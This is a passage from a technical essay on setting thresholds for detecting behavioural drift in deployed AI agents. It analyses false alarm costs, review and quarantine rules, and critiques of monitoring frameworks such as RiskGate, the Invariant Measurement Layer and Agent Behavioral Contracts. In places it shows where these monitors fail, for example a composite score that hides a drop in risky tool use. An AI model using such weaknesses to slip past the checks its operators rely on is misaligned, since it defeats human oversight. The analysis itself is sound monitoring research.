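Suppose 1 window in 100 comes from a drifted agent. Out of 10,000 windows, a threshold of 16 flags 86 of the 100 from drifted agents and 439 of the 9,900 from unchanged agents. Only 86 of the 525 flags, about 16%, are correct.

Overall accuracy hides this problem. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch et al., 2026) discusses a skin-cancer app with a claimed accuracy of 99.8% in detecting melanoma. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that an app that always reported no melanoma could score about as well. Similarly, a monitor that never flagged the support agent would be correct for 99% of windows, while the threshold of 16 is correct for 95.5%.

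False alarms also make reviewers less attentive. AWS warns that treating every anomaly as equally urgent leads teams to ignore genuine ones. If tired reviewers dismissed half of the real flags, the effective power of a 16-error threshold would fall from 86% to 43%. A 20-error threshold with careful reviewers would have 53% power and raise about one-sixteenth as many false alarms.

Another option is to flag drift only when two consecutive windows cross the threshold. If the windows are independent, a threshold of 16 flags an unchanged agent 0.2% of the time and a drifted agent 73% of the time. Requiring the second window raises the share of flags that are correct from 16% to 79%.

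However, pooling the extra data detects drift more often than using it for confirmation. An operator who pools the same 400 runs and requires 34 errors gets a power of 86% instead of 73%, with almost the same false alarm rate, 0.21%. The confirmation rule loses information because it counts 16 errors and 30 errors as the same evidence, and it clears an agent that has 15 errors in one window and 25 in the next. Its advantage is that the first flag can start a low-effort investigation a day earlier.

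Both calculations assume that the windows are independent. If the flags from two windows have a correlation of 0.3, for instance because a busy week raises errors in both, the share of confirmed flags that are right falls from 79% to about 35%. Overlapping windows are also correlated. If consecutive windows share 150 of their 200 runs, an unchanged agent that crosses the threshold at one check crosses it again at the next more than 40% of the time, so the second flag adds little evidence of drift.

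The figure of 1 in 100 is an estimate, and it can change from one day to the next. If a provider has just announced a new version of the model, the operator might put the chance of drift at 20%. At the same threshold of 16, about 83% of flags would then be right. An operator can therefore use a lower threshold for a few days after a known change than in a month without one.

### The threshold that minimises cost

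Let π be the probability of drift before the operator looks at the window. Let C<sub>F</sub> be the extra cost of flagging an unchanged agent, and C<sub>M</sub> the extra cost of leaving a drifted agent alone. Flagging is the cheaper choice when the expected cost of a miss exceeds the expected cost of a false alarm, which happens when

P(window | drift) / P(window | no drift) > ((1 − π)/π) × (C<sub>F</sub>/C<sub>M</sub>)

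For x errors in 200 runs, the left side is 2<sup>x</sup> × (0.90/0.95)<sup>200−x</sup>, and each additional error multiplies it by about 2.1. Put more simply, the rule is to flag the agent when the probability of drift, given the window, exceeds C<sub>F</sub>/(C<sub>F</sub> + C<sub>M</sub>).

The rule shows how bad a miss must be, relative to a false alarm, to justify a given threshold. With a 1% chance of drift, a threshold of 16 minimises loss if a miss is between 32 and 67 times as bad as a false alarm. A threshold of 28 is justified only if a false alarm is at least 117 times as bad as a miss. An operator who adopts a 5% budget out of habit also accepts such a ratio without choosing it.

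So far each window has been a single decision. With repeated checks, the cost of a miss becomes a cost of delay. With independent windows and a power of w, the flag comes after 1/w windows on average. If each drifted window up to the flag costs C<sub>D</sub>, the average cost from one episode of drift to the next is

N × f × C<sub>F</sub> + C<sub>D</sub>/w

where N is the number of unchanged windows between episodes and f is the false alarm rate. The table gives the cheapest threshold under each approach, with a 1% chance of drift for the single decision and 100 unchanged windows between episodes for the repeated check.

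| Cost of a drifted window, relative to a false alarm | Cheapest threshold, single decision | Cheapest threshold, repeated checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 errors | 20 errors |
| 10 | 18 errors | 17 errors |
| 100 | 15 errors | 15 errors |
| 1,000 | 12 errors | 12 errors |

Rough estimates of the relative harm of a drifted window and a false alarm are good enough, because a tenfold change in that ratio moves the threshold by only about three errors. A large mistake in the threshold itself still matters. If a drifted window is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, a threshold of 28 causes about fifteen times as much harm per episode as a threshold of 17, nearly all of it because 23 windows pass on average before the drift is flagged.

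These results assume that drift always doubles the error rate. A smaller rise causes less loss per window but takes longer to detect. An operator who expects rises of several sizes would have to average the losses across them.

### Why a review and a suspension need different thresholds

Suppose an unnecessary review of the support agent costs $100 in staff time, a day with twice the normal errors costs $1,000, and an unnecessary suspension costs $5,000 in lost service. By the rule above, a review is worthwhile when the probability of drift exceeds 100/1,100, or 9%, and a suspension is worthwhile when it exceeds 5,000/6,000, or 83%. If the probability of drift was 1% beforehand, the operator should start a review at 18 errors and suspend the agent at 23.

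The second threshold catches only 27% of windows after the error rate doubles. This is acceptable because the drifted agent will probably already be under review, and the reviewer can suspend it on better evidence than an error count.

The right threshold depends on whether the operator can undo the response to an alarm, as well as on what the response costs. If a false alarm only triggers a review, the matter ends when the reviewer finds nothing wrong. If it leads the operator to erase the agent's accumulated memory or cancel customers' orders, later data cannot reverse the damage, so it is better to wait for more data before acting. But waiting is risky when the agent itself takes irreversible actions, such as sending payments. The operator can then set a low threshold for a step that is easy to reverse, such as holding payments for approval, and a high one for anything permanent.

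### Two stages and three budgets

Narayanan and Nagaraj build this distinction into their monitor for written reasoning. If the cosine distance is between the threshold δ and 1.5δ, the agent goes under review and keeps running while a human validator reads a random sample of its recent reasoning. Above 1.5δ, the agent and every agent that depends on its output go into quarantine. The agent returns only after a full revalidation. An agent also goes into quarantine if its review isn't finished within 2 days for the riskiest tier, 5 for the middle tier or 14 for the lowest.

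They argue that a single cut-off cannot suit both the decision to have a human look at an agent and the decision to take it offline. That fits the cost calculation above. However, they don't derive the factor of 1.5. They describe the second cut-off as a distance too large to be plausible for an unchanged agent, and whether 1.5δ is that large depends on the statistic.

The number of independent components makes a large difference, as it does in the half-split calibration. The table uses the chi-squared approximation and a 5% budget for review.

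| Independent components | Example | Unchanged windows above 1.5 times the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Squared deviation of an error rate | 1.6% |
| 3 | KL divergence for four tools | 0.8% |
| 20 | | 0.06% |
| 127 | The simulated reasoning embeddings | about 1 in 20 million |

In the simulation, the second cut-off almost never quarantines an unchanged agent. An operator who used the same factor to monitor the support agent's tool mix would quarantine an unchanged agent about once in 120 windows. Real reasoning embeddings probably fall between the last two rows.

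A second quantile of the bootstrap distribution would be easier to defend, because the operator could choose the rate of false quarantines directly. It would need more computing, because with the 1,000 repetitions that Narayanan and Nagaraj use, the 99.9th percentile depends on the one or two largest values.

The time limit matters more than the factor. If the validators resolved none of their false flags within two days, a 5% budget for reviews would become a 5% rate of false quarantines, however large the factor. An agent with few runs is especially at risk of false quarantine. At ten runs a day, the latest 100 runs cover ten days, so one unlucky cluster of runs can keep the distance above δ long after the deadline.

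The false alarm budgets are harder to explain. Narayanan and Nagaraj assign tiers with a score,

R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T

where I is the harm an error could do, from 1 to 10, A is the agent's autonomy, from 1 to 5, and T is a measure of its tools that counts an irreversible one, such as trade execution, ten times as heavily as read-only access to internal data. A score of at least 28.5 puts an agent in the top tier, and a score below 15.2 puts it in the lowest. The budgets are 5% for the top tier, 1% for the middle tier and 10% for the lowest.

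If a review costs about the same in every tier, the cost rule would give the most dangerous agents the largest false-alarm budget, since missing their drift costs most. Narayanan and Nagaraj instead give agents that look up reference data twice the budget of agents that execute trades, and they give the middle tier the smallest budget. They explain only that the budgets balance the volume of alerts against sensitivity. A larger budget could make up for the lowest tier's small baseline of 50 runs, but that wouldn't explain why the middle tier, with a baseline of 200, has a smaller budget than the top tier, with 500.

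The simulated inventory has four agents in the top tier, six in the middle and seven in the lowest. If none of them had drifted, one check of all 17 would produce an average of 0.96 false alarms. The lowest tier, whose agents can do the least damage, would account for 0.7 of these, or nearly three-quarters.

The budgets also ignore how many other agents depend on each agent in the inventory. Quarantining the trade execution agent stops six others, whereas the system that indexes logs and documents has no dependents. A false quarantine of the trade execution agent is therefore far more disruptive than the difference in tiers reflects. Even within a tier, a false quarantine is more disruptive when the agent has more dependents.

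### RiskGate and the price of an error

Marín and Chaudhary's framework, RiskGate, adjusts its threshold from experience. It allows or blocks each action an agent proposes, and blocks, among other reasons, when the KL divergence of recent behaviour exceeds the threshold. It sets the initial threshold much as the resampling methods do for a single check, by simulating 5,000 windows from the baseline. It splits a false alarm budget of 1% equally between two channels, the latest 300 transaction outcomes and the latest 200 tool calls.

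A bandit algorithm, which learns by trial which of several options pays best, then chooses among seven or eight candidate thresholds. At each step it picks the candidate a with the highest value of

Q(a) + √2 × √(ln W / W(a))

Here Q(a) is the average reward from that candidate so far, W(a) is the number of times the algorithm has used it, and W is the total for all candidates. The second term favours candidates with little data, so the algorithm keeps exploring. Both the rewards and the counts lose 0.1% of their weight at every step, so recent experience counts more. Once the bandit moves away from the calibrated threshold, the 1% budget no longer applies.

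What the algorithm learns depends on its rewards:

| | Block | Allow |
|---|---|---|
| **Real anomaly** | +1.5 | −1 |
| **No anomaly** | −2 | +0.5 |

Marín and Chaudhary set a penalty of 2 for a false alarm and 1 for a miss, which makes the algorithm less likely to block. If correct decisions earned nothing, blocking would be the better choice only when the probability of an anomaly exceeded two-thirds. They describe their design as conservative, meaning that it accepts some false alarms to avoid safety violations, and cite the larger penalty for false alarms as the formal expression of that policy, but the penalty works against it.

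The rewards for correct decisions offset this. Allowing a real anomaly instead of blocking it loses 1.5 − (−1), or 2.5 points, and blocking a normal action instead of allowing it loses 0.5 − (−2), also 2.5 points. The two mistakes are therefore equally bad, and blocking has the higher expected reward when the probability of an anomaly is above 50%. RiskGate rescales the rewards to between 0 and 1 before using them, but the two losses stay equal.

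Treating misses and false alarms as equally bad is defensible for some businesses, but it does not fit the rest of the argument. In a worked example about fraud, Marín and Chaudhary write that missed fraud costs vastly more than blocked legitimate transactions. They also point out that a human can reverse a mistaken block but not a leak or a settled payment. For the support agent, with drift in 1 of 100 windows, weighting the two errors equally leads to a threshold of 21 errors, which misses 56% of windows after the error rate doubles. Blocking at a 10% probability would be worthwhile only if the reward for a miss were −21 instead of −1.

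Even with better rewards, the algorithm might learn too slowly to be useful. Past decisions lose 0.1% of their weight at every step, so its record is equivalent to about 1,000 decisions, or 125 for each of eight candidate thresholds. If 1% of decisions involve a real anomaly, each candidate's record contains roughly one. With 125 uses each, the exploration term is about 0.33, while the average rewards of the support agent's thresholds of 16 and 21 differ by only about 0.03 on the same scale, so the algorithm would keep trying all the candidates almost equally often.

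The algorithm also needs to know which decisions were right. Marín and Chaudhary note that this information comes from fraud investigations or analysts' reviews, hours to months after the decision. If an agent makes 200 decisions a day, a verdict that arrives after a month is about a decision made 6,000 steps earlier, far beyond the algorithm's memory. Their theoretical bound on the algorithm's losses holds only if the delays follow a stable pattern, which a backlog during an incident would break.

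Two other mechanisms can override the bandit. A controller called Autopilot may tighten thresholds but never loosen them, so only a human can undo excessive tightening. This part of RiskGate does match the stated caution. The other mechanism, a kill switch, restores conservative fixed thresholds when the bandit becomes unstable. It adds 0.6 times a standardised score for how much the rewards vary to 0.4 times a standardised score for how often the bandit changes its choice, and acts when the sum exceeds 3.

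Marín and Chaudhary interpret this limit as roughly three standard deviations, which would be correct if the two scores always moved together. If the scores are independent, their weighted sum has a standard deviation of √(0.6² + 0.4²), or 0.72, so a limit of 3 is more than four standard deviations from the mean. For normally distributed scores, false triggers would then be about 85 times rarer than Marín and Chaudhary's reading implies, and the switch would be slower to react to real problems.

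Marín and Chaudhary report no measured detection or false alarm rates and leave empirical evaluation to later work. Their worked examples of a fraud attack and of growing bias apply the equations to invented figures.

### What the law and supervisors require

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring a threshold. It requires "high-risk" systems, which include many used in education, law enforcement and public services, to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently throughout their life. Under *Article 9*, providers must test these systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined beforehand and suited to the system's purpose. The Act sets no figure for the accuracy level or the thresholds.

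The technical standards that will support the Act are also unlikely to set an acceptable error rate. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues examined the plans for the standard on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2, and expect it to cover how providers select, measure and document metrics. European standards bodies usually avoid difficult value judgments, and there is no scientific consensus on acceptable error rates across so many uses. Providers will have to list their metrics, justify them and state the accuracy they expect, including for particular groups of people. But they will decide how much error is acceptable, subject to later scrutiny by the authorities.

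The testing rule mainly concerns systems before they reach the market. Drift after that point falls under post-market monitoring, and each provider of a high-risk system needs a written plan for it. The original law, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*, required the European Commission to adopt an implementing act with a template and a list of required elements by February 2026. The European Union has since replaced this with a duty to issue guidance, including a template, by 2 September 2027. Until the guidance is issued, providers have no official model for the plan, and the new wording does not call for numerical limits.

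US bank supervisors have long issued guidance on monitoring statistical models. The latest version, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies in April, excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" and refers banks to their own risk management practices. For the models it covers, it suggests adjusting, recalibrating or redeveloping a model whose results persistently fall outside the bank's "established performance thresholds". The bank sets those thresholds, and the guidance is not enforceable.

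This may change. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, one of the other two agencies, announced plans in *Model Risk Management* (2026) for a request for information on how banks use AI, including agents.

Industry guidance is no more specific. AWS's *RAIMON01-BP02 Set operational performance baselines and apply methods for drift detection* recommends control charts and change-point detection, and refers readers to the section on operation and monitoring in ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The AWS guidance leaves the acceptable deviation to pre-built or custom rules. Even a pre-built rule trades false alarms against missed drift, so an operator who adopts one should at least calculate both rates for their agent.

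## What do the published guarantees for agent drift prove?

There is no official threshold to adopt, so an operator might prefer one with a mathematical guarantee. Two proposals from 2026 offer theorems about drift in agents, but neither gives a false alarm rate that holds for a real agent. The first is a score meant to reveal drift, with an argument that checking actions against rules cannot do so. The second is a model in which drift builds up while a monitor keeps correcting it, with a derived limit on how far the drift goes.

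### Drift that breaks no rule

Many operators already check each action against fixed rules, such as a ban on deleting records. When the support agent starts to edit records and send messages more often, the rules still permit every call, so a rule checker reports no violations before or after the shift.

*From Admission to Invariants* (Fernandez, 2026) turns this observation into a theorem. A trace τ is a sequence of actions, and A<sub>0</sub> is the set of traces that count as accepted behaviour when the operator approves the agent. The signal g(τ) is 1 if the trace breaks a rule and 0 otherwise. The rules apply only to individual actions, for example whether a tool is forbidden or whether a task has passed through too many agents. According to the theorem, no function of g can tell whether a trace belongs to A<sub>0</sub>, provided A<sub>0</sub> contains some but not all traces.

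If neither of two traces breaks a rule but only one is acceptable, g is 0 for both, so nothing calculated from g can tell them apart.

But such a pair does not always exist. Suppose the operator's only requirement is that the agent never deletes a record, and the rules forbid exactly that. A trace is then acceptable exactly when it contains no deletion, so g identifies accepted behaviour perfectly. A<sub>0</sub> contains some traces but not all, so the theorem is false as stated. Fernandez requires the rules to be independent of A<sub>0</sub>, but a checker can apply its rules without consulting A<sub>0</sub> and still classify every trace correctly.

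The proof misses this case because it relies on the assumption that an unacceptable trace violates some limit on overall behaviour, such as a minimum share of safe tools. Even under that assumption, the step that replaces any forbidden actions with safe ones can fail, because it requires the trace to remain unacceptable. Suppose at least 70% of actions must be safe, and a trace has 65% safe, 25% borderline and 10% forbidden actions. The replacement raises the safe share to 75%, which makes the trace acceptable.

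The theorem becomes correct if we add the assumption that some unacceptable behaviour breaks no rule. This assumption is reasonable for most agents, but the conclusion then follows almost immediately, and the theorem adds little to the tool-mix example.

The result also applies only to what can be learned from g. A log of permitted calls contains the whole tool mix, even if the violation signal never changes. Fernandez writes that every practical enforcement mechanism he knows of fits the assumption that each action is judged separately, but some rules look at more than one action. A limit of 20 messages in any 200 calls does this, as does RiskGate, which blocks actions when the KL divergence of recent behaviour is too high. Fernandez accepts that the theorem would not apply to a checker with access to A<sub>0</sub>, and proposes a separate monitor with that access.

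### The Invariant Measurement Layer

Fernandez's monitor, the Invariant Measurement Layer, keeps a frozen record of the agent's first 50 steps and calculates

D = 0.40 D<sub>t</sub> + 0.35 D<sub>c</sub> + 0.25 D<sub>l</sub>

- D<sub>t</sub> is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the current tool mix and the recorded one.
- D<sub>c</sub> is the average risk of the agent's actions, on a scale from 0 to 1 that the operator sets for each tool.
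- D<sub>l</sub> is the change in average delegation depth (how many levels of agents a task passes through), divided by twice the baseline standard deviation and capped at 1.

To reduce noise, each new score counts for 15% and the previous smoothed score for 85%.

The second term measures the level of risk without subtracting a baseline. In Fernandez's simulation, sending a message has a risk of 0.60. An agent that has only ever sent messages would score 0.35 × 0.60, or 0.21, without any drift, which is above the threshold of 0.20 used in most of the experiments.

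The same term can also hide drift. The simulated agent's tool use starts at 75% safe tools (which read or query data), 20% borderline tools and 5% risky ones. Suppose the agent stops writing, sending and executing, which made up a quarter of its tool use. The change in its tool mix adds about 0.055 to the score, taking the divergence in bits, but the lower average risk removes about 0.045, so the total rises by only 0.01.

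### The bound on detection delay

Fernandez proves that, for a fixed distribution of behaviour, the score converges to its true value as data accumulate. The proof treats actions as independent draws. A second result concerns delay. With probability at least 1 − α, the score reaches the threshold no later than step

T = t<sub>0</sub> + (c<sub>0</sub>/p<sub>1</sub>²) ln(1/α)

Here α is the chance of missing this deadline, not the false alarm budget. From step t<sub>0</sub> onwards, p<sub>1</sub> is the probability that the true deviation exceeds the threshold by a set margin. In Fernandez's model, the true deviation at each step is a fixed number, so this probability is either 0 or 1.

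Fernandez says only that the constant c<sub>0</sub> is proportional to the number of tools times the square of the number of delegation levels, without giving the proportionality factor, so an operator cannot use the formula for planning. With six tools and five levels, the product is 150. For p<sub>1</sub> = 1 and α = 5%, the deadline then falls about 450 steps after t<sub>0</sub> if the factor is 1, and about 45,000 steps after it if the factor is 100.

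The theorem guarantees that a drifted agent's score will cross the threshold by a certain step, but it does not limit false alarms, in which an unchanged agent's score crosses the threshold. A monitor that flagged every agent at its first step would satisfy the guarantee.

A simpler corollary covers steady drift. If the deviation grows by at least r per step, detection takes at most (θ + ε)/r steps from the start of the drift, where θ is the threshold and ε allows for estimation error. With θ = 0.20, ε = 0.02 and r = 0.001, detection takes at most 220 steps.

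Fernandez checks this corollary against three simulated runs, and all three meet the limit. The check is circular because the growth rate used to predict each run's delay is calculated from that same run, as the final score divided by the 250 steps after drift began. In two of the runs, the resulting deadlines are steps 303 and 309. Those runs end at step 300, so crossing the threshold at any point would have met the deadline. In the third, the deadline is step 191 and the score crosses the threshold at step 130. That score climbs quickly and then levels off, and a curve of that shape always reaches the threshold before a straight line drawn to its end point does.

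### Simulations, a workflow and a mock model

Fernandez simulated three kinds of drift: a shift towards borderline tools, deeper delegation, and a broader "context" shift towards both borderline and risky tools. Fernandez also ran two tests on n8n, a platform for automating workflows, and LangGraph, a framework for building agents. Delays in the table are measured from the start of drift.

| Test | Threshold | Steps until the flag | Final score |
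|---|---|---|---|
| Tool drift, 300 steps | 0.20 | 206 | 0.217 |
| Delegation drift, 300 steps | 0.20 | 80 | 0.389 |
| Context drift, 300 steps | 0.20 | 208 | 0.213 |
| Tool drift, 1,000 steps | 0.20 | 744 | 0.229 |
| Delegation drift, 1,000 steps | 0.20 | 286 | 0.393 |
| Context drift, 1,000 steps | 0.20 | 752 | 0.227 |
| n8n | 0.30 | 9 | 0.403 |
| LangGraph, average of six runs | 0.20 | 126 | 0.343 |

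These delays differ from those in the abstract, which says detection took 9 to 258 steps from the onset of drift. The 258 figure is measured from the start of the run, but drift began at step 50. The range also omits the 1,000-step runs, where detection took up to 752 steps. Those runs seem to spread the same total shift over more steps, since otherwise the score would have crossed the threshold at the same step as in the shorter runs.

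The rule checker found no violations in any test, but violations were impossible in the simulations. The two forbidden tools were not among the six that the agent could use, and delegation reached at most five levels, against a limit of ten.

The monitor was slow to flag severe simulated drift. In the 300-step test of tool drift, the share of safe tools fell from 75% to 15%, and the flag came after 206 steps of drift. If the share fell evenly until the end of the run, it was down to about 26% by then. A plain count of calls to safe tools would have done better. An operator could flag the agent when at most 25 of the latest 50 calls use safe tools, which happens in only about one window in 8,000 for an unchanged agent. With the same even decline, the expected count falls to 25 after about 130 steps of drift. One reason for the monitor's slow response is that its composite score barely separates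 accepted behaviour (0.154 over the first 50 steps) from drifted behaviour (0.217 over the last 50).

The nine-step delay on n8n is not comparable with the others. The smoothed score could rise from 0.095 to 0.30 in nine steps only if the unsmoothed score jumped to about 0.36, so the change must have been large and abrupt. Fernandez describes the pipeline as live but lists a random seed for the trace, which suggests a program generated the tool calls.

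The LangGraph test replaced the language model with a "MockLLM", a program that picks tools according to preset probabilities. This makes the runs reproducible. The test shows that the monitor works inside an agent framework, but not how the score behaves with a real model, which Fernandez leaves to later work. None of the tests includes a long run without drift, so the false alarm rate is unknown at either threshold.

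### What a behavioural contract promises

The second proposal, *Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026), does use real models. It borrows the idea of a contract from software engineering, where a component must meet stated conditions before, during and after it runs. The contract sets hard rules, which the agent must never break, and soft rules, which the agent may break if it recovers soon enough. For an agent that gives financial advice, a hard rule might forbid revealing personal data, and a soft rule might require a professional tone. When the agent breaks a soft rule, a monitor can prompt the model again with a correction.

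An agent "(p, δ, k)-satisfies" its contract over a session if it meets two conditions:

1. With probability at least p, it keeps every hard rule at every step.
2. With probability at least p, whenever the share of soft rules it keeps falls below 1 − δ, the share returns to at least 1 − δ within k steps.

Bhardwaj gives the example of p = 0.99, δ = 0.10 and k = 3. With ten soft rules, the agent may break any one of them indefinitely. If it breaks two at once, it has three steps to get back to following at least nine.

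This guarantee covers compliance with rules and does not compare the agent's behavior with a baseline. An agent that breaks two soft rules on three of every four steps still meets the second condition, because it always recovers in time. It could go from near-perfect compliance to that pattern without violating its contract.

*AgentAssay* (2026), a framework for testing agents, gives a different version of the same guarantee, which requires the agent's compliance rate to exceed p over k consecutive observations while a drift score stays below δ. This version would limit drift. However, *AgentAssay*'s argument that passing its tests certifies the guarantee uses only pass rates, which do not limit the drift score. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026), a sequel to the original paper, warns of another misreading, in which soft compliance may never fall short by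 more than δ.

Bhardwaj also proves that recovery makes long sessions more reliable. If an agent complies at each step with probability 99%, independently of other steps, it gets through 100 steps without a violation only 37% of the time. If the monitor repairs 95% of violations, the chance that every violation in those 100 steps is repaired is at least 95%. The exact probability after n steps is 0.9995<sup>n</sup>, which still decays exponentially but 20 times more slowly, falling to 37% after about 2,000 steps. Bhardwaj describes this as turning exponential decay into linear decay, but the linear formula is only a lower bound.

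### A model in which drift corrects itself

Separately from the satisfaction condition, Bhardwaj defines a drift score:

D = w<sub>c</sub>(1 − C) + w<sub>d</sub> JS

C is the weighted share of rules the agent follows, and JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, in bits, between its recent actions and those in a reference session. The score lies between 0 and 1. The first paper left out the default weights because of a patent claim. Bhardwaj and colleagues published them after the claim was withdrawn, as 0.6 for rules and 0.4 for divergence.

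With these weights, the score responds much more to broken rules than to changes in the tool mix. The support agent's shift has a divergence of 0.013 bits, which adds 0.005 to the score, while breaking one of twelve equally weighted rules adds 0.05.

To predict the score, Bhardwaj uses the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process, a standard model of a quantity that random shocks disturb and a restoring force pulls back:

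dD = (α − γD) dt + σ dW

In a short time dt, drift accumulates at rate α, the contract's enforcement removes it at rate γ times its current level, and a random term of size σ pushes it up or down. (This α is unrelated to the false alarm budget.) The correction grows with the drift until the two balance at D = α/γ. In the long run, the score follows a normal distribution with that mean and a variance of σ²/(2γ). The probability that it exceeds the mean by more than η at any given moment is at most

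exp(−γη²/σ²)

If α = 0.02, γ = 0.2 and σ = 0.05, the mean is 0.02/0.2, or 0.1, and the standard deviation is about 0.08. A score of 0.4 is 0.3 above the mean, so the bound is exp(−0.2 × 0.09/0.0025) = exp(−7.2), or about 0.0007. The exact normal probability is about a tenth of that.

If these parameters described a real agent in its accepted state, 0.4 would be a usable threshold. But the bound applies to a single check. The support agent's runs over 90 days require 18,000 checks, one per run. Over that many checks, the bound allows an average of up to 13 crossings, while the exact probability gives an average of about one.

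The condition that Bhardwaj emphasises, γ > α, is much weaker. It keeps mean drift below 1, but the score can never exceed 1, so this guarantees very little. With α = 0.02 and γ = 0.021, the condition holds and mean drift is 0.95, close to the worst possible score. An operator who wants a mean of 0.1 needs γ to be ten times α.

The model also fits the bounded score poorly. The score cannot be negative, but a normal distribution has no limits, and in the worked example it puts about 10% of its probability below zero. Bhardwaj calls this share negligible for well-designed contracts, meaning those whose standard deviation is small compared with the mean. Bhardwaj and colleagues call it negligible but not zero.

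A more basic limitation is that the theorem assumes enforcement pulls the agent back in proportion to its drift, at constant rates. The result is correct for Ornstein-Uhlenbeck processes, but it applies to an agent only if that assumption holds. A provider's update could change α overnight. If α doubled to 0.04, mean drift would rise to 0.2 and the bound on exceeding 0.4 would rise from 0.0007 to 0.04. Operators need to detect this kind of change, but the guarantee holds only while it has not happened.

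### Does the model describe real sessions?

Bhardwaj tested the contracts in 1,980 sessions with up to seven models, which gave financial advice on ten tasks. Agents with a contract had its rules in their prompt and received corrections, while the others were given only the task and its context. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each reply followed the rules.

In the first experiment, with 420 sessions of six turns, agents with contracts broke soft rules an average of 6.15 times per session, compared with 0.10 times for agents without them. Bhardwaj calls this a "transparency effect" and argues that contracts reveal violations that would otherwise go unseen. That explanation doesn't fit the design, because he replayed the no-contract sessions through the same evaluator and still found almost no violations. Either the contracts made agents break more soft rules, or the evaluation treated the two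 groups differently.

The results for GPT-5.2 weakly support the second possibility. The model averaged 6.07 soft violations in six turns, with a soft compliance of 0.831 and very little variation between sessions. If one of the six soft rules failed on every turn, there would be six violations and a compliance of 0.833. A failure that constant may be due more to the rule's wording or the judge than to the agent.

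The second experiment addressed the drift model directly, with four models and twelve-turn sessions. The table shows the results for agents with contracts.

| Model | Mean drift | Highest drift | Successful recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.109 | 0.169 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.180 | 0.253 | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.069 | 0.144 | 50% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.198 | 0.264 | 17% |

The shape of the drift curves is evidence against Bhardwaj's conclusion that drift stayed bounded as the model predicts. An Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process that starts below its long-run mean rises fastest at first, on average, and then levels off. GPT-5.2's drift instead stayed near 0.083 for eight turns and then doubled to 0.169 by turn 12, the last one. The other models also drifted more in the second half. If a score is still rising when the session ends, we can't tell where it will settle. The fitted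 Ornstein-Uhlenbeck model explained between 49% and 75% of the variation.

Models that recovered more often did not necessarily drift less, either. Llama recovered half as often as Claude, but its mean drift was less than half of Claude's. Four models are too few to establish a pattern, and they differ in other ways.

The experiment also does not show that enforcement reduced drift, because Bhardwaj calculated no drift score for agents without contracts. He predicted that their drift would keep growing, but said they had no contract to serve as a reference for the score. However, he had replayed their sessions against the contract to count violations, so he could have calculated at least the part of the score that concerns rules.

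A later experiment with 600 sessions removed parts of the contract one at a time. Under the drift model, switching off recovery should reduce γ and raise mean drift. But GPT-5.2's mean drift was 0.084 with the full contract, without recovery, and with no rules. Each of the other three models also had the same mean in every condition. Bhardwaj takes this as evidence that drift monitoring works independently of the rules. However, his definition of the drift score includes broken rules, so removing every rule should have lowered the score.

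Separate sessions with random outputs seem unlikely to agree to three decimal places in every condition. The paper also describes its compliance scores inconsistently, in one passage as reflecting the state before recovery and in another as based on the corrected reply. Scores taken before the correction would miss its immediate effect.

### Chains of agents that share a model

Bhardwaj extends the guarantee to chains of agents by multiplying probabilities. If five agents each satisfy their contract 95% of the time, and the four handoffs between them each succeed 98% of the time, the chain works at least 71% of the time. This requires that, given acceptable input, each agent's chance of success does not depend on what happened inside the earlier agents.

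Bhardwaj and colleagues tested that assumption on 18,000 tasks, each passed from one agent to another, with fixed scoring rules instead of an AI judge. When both agents ran on the same small Mistral model, both failed on 90% of the tasks where either failed. Using a different model for the second agent significantly weakened the link between their failures. Choosing that model from a different vendor made no significant further difference.

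Multiplying the agents' rates as if they failed independently is too pessimistic when every agent in a chain has to succeed, because shared failures fall on the same tasks, but too optimistic when one agent is there to catch another's mistakes. Agents in the same-model condition succeeded about 61% of the time. If two of them failed independently, both would fail on 15% of tasks, but with the measured overlap both fail on about 37%. Having one copy of a model review another therefore gives an operator much less protection than independent failures would.

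The sequel replaces multiplication with a calculation that assumes nothing about how failures are related. It finds the lowest reliability consistent with how often the stages succeed alone and together. On data from a four-stage system, the calculation guaranteed a success rate of at least 25% using single stages and pairs, and at least 41% when it also used groups of three. A companion method remains valid however often the operator checks the results. But each certificate covers only the mix of tasks, model versions and arrangement of agents that produced its data. It no longer applies when a provider updates the model or users start asking for different things, which are two of the main causes of drift.

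### A reliability index used as a drift threshold

*Qualixar OS* attributes its threshold for suspending AI judges over extreme divergence, Θ = 0.877, to Bhardwaj's framework. It cites a calibration on "18K agent sessions" and refers readers to the framework's paper for a sensitivity analysis.

In the framework, however, Bhardwaj uses Θ for a reliability index rather than a divergence. The index is a weighted average of compliance, stability, recovery and resistance to stress, and higher values are better. *Qualixar OS* also calls Θ the reliability index when it reviews earlier work, but then uses the symbol for a limit on divergence, where higher values are worse. Bhardwaj leaves the thresholds for his drift score to be calibrated for each deployment.

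The sample size does not match either, since the first paper reports 1,980 sessions. The sequel analyses 18,000 tasks, but it appeared four months after *Qualixar OS* and used them to measure joint failures. The value 0.877 would be plausible as a reliability index, because the four models' averages in the twelve-turn sessions ranged from 0.881 to 0.959. A mix-up of symbols most likely turned a reliability value into a divergence threshold, although the exact source of 0.877 is unclear.

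Under this threshold, even a judge whose approval rate fell from 95% to 5% would stay in service, because the divergence between its old and new verdicts is only 0.71 bits.

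## Which baseline should the agent be compared with?

Fernandez and Bhardwaj both measure drift from a record made at the start of an agent's service. A fixed baseline goes out of date because customers ask for different things in January than in June, and an agent with a memory learns from its work. An operator can instead use a moving baseline, such as the agent's last ten days, but this baseline adjusts to a slow decline as well as to harmless changes, which makes the decline harder to detect.

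### A slow rise under each baseline

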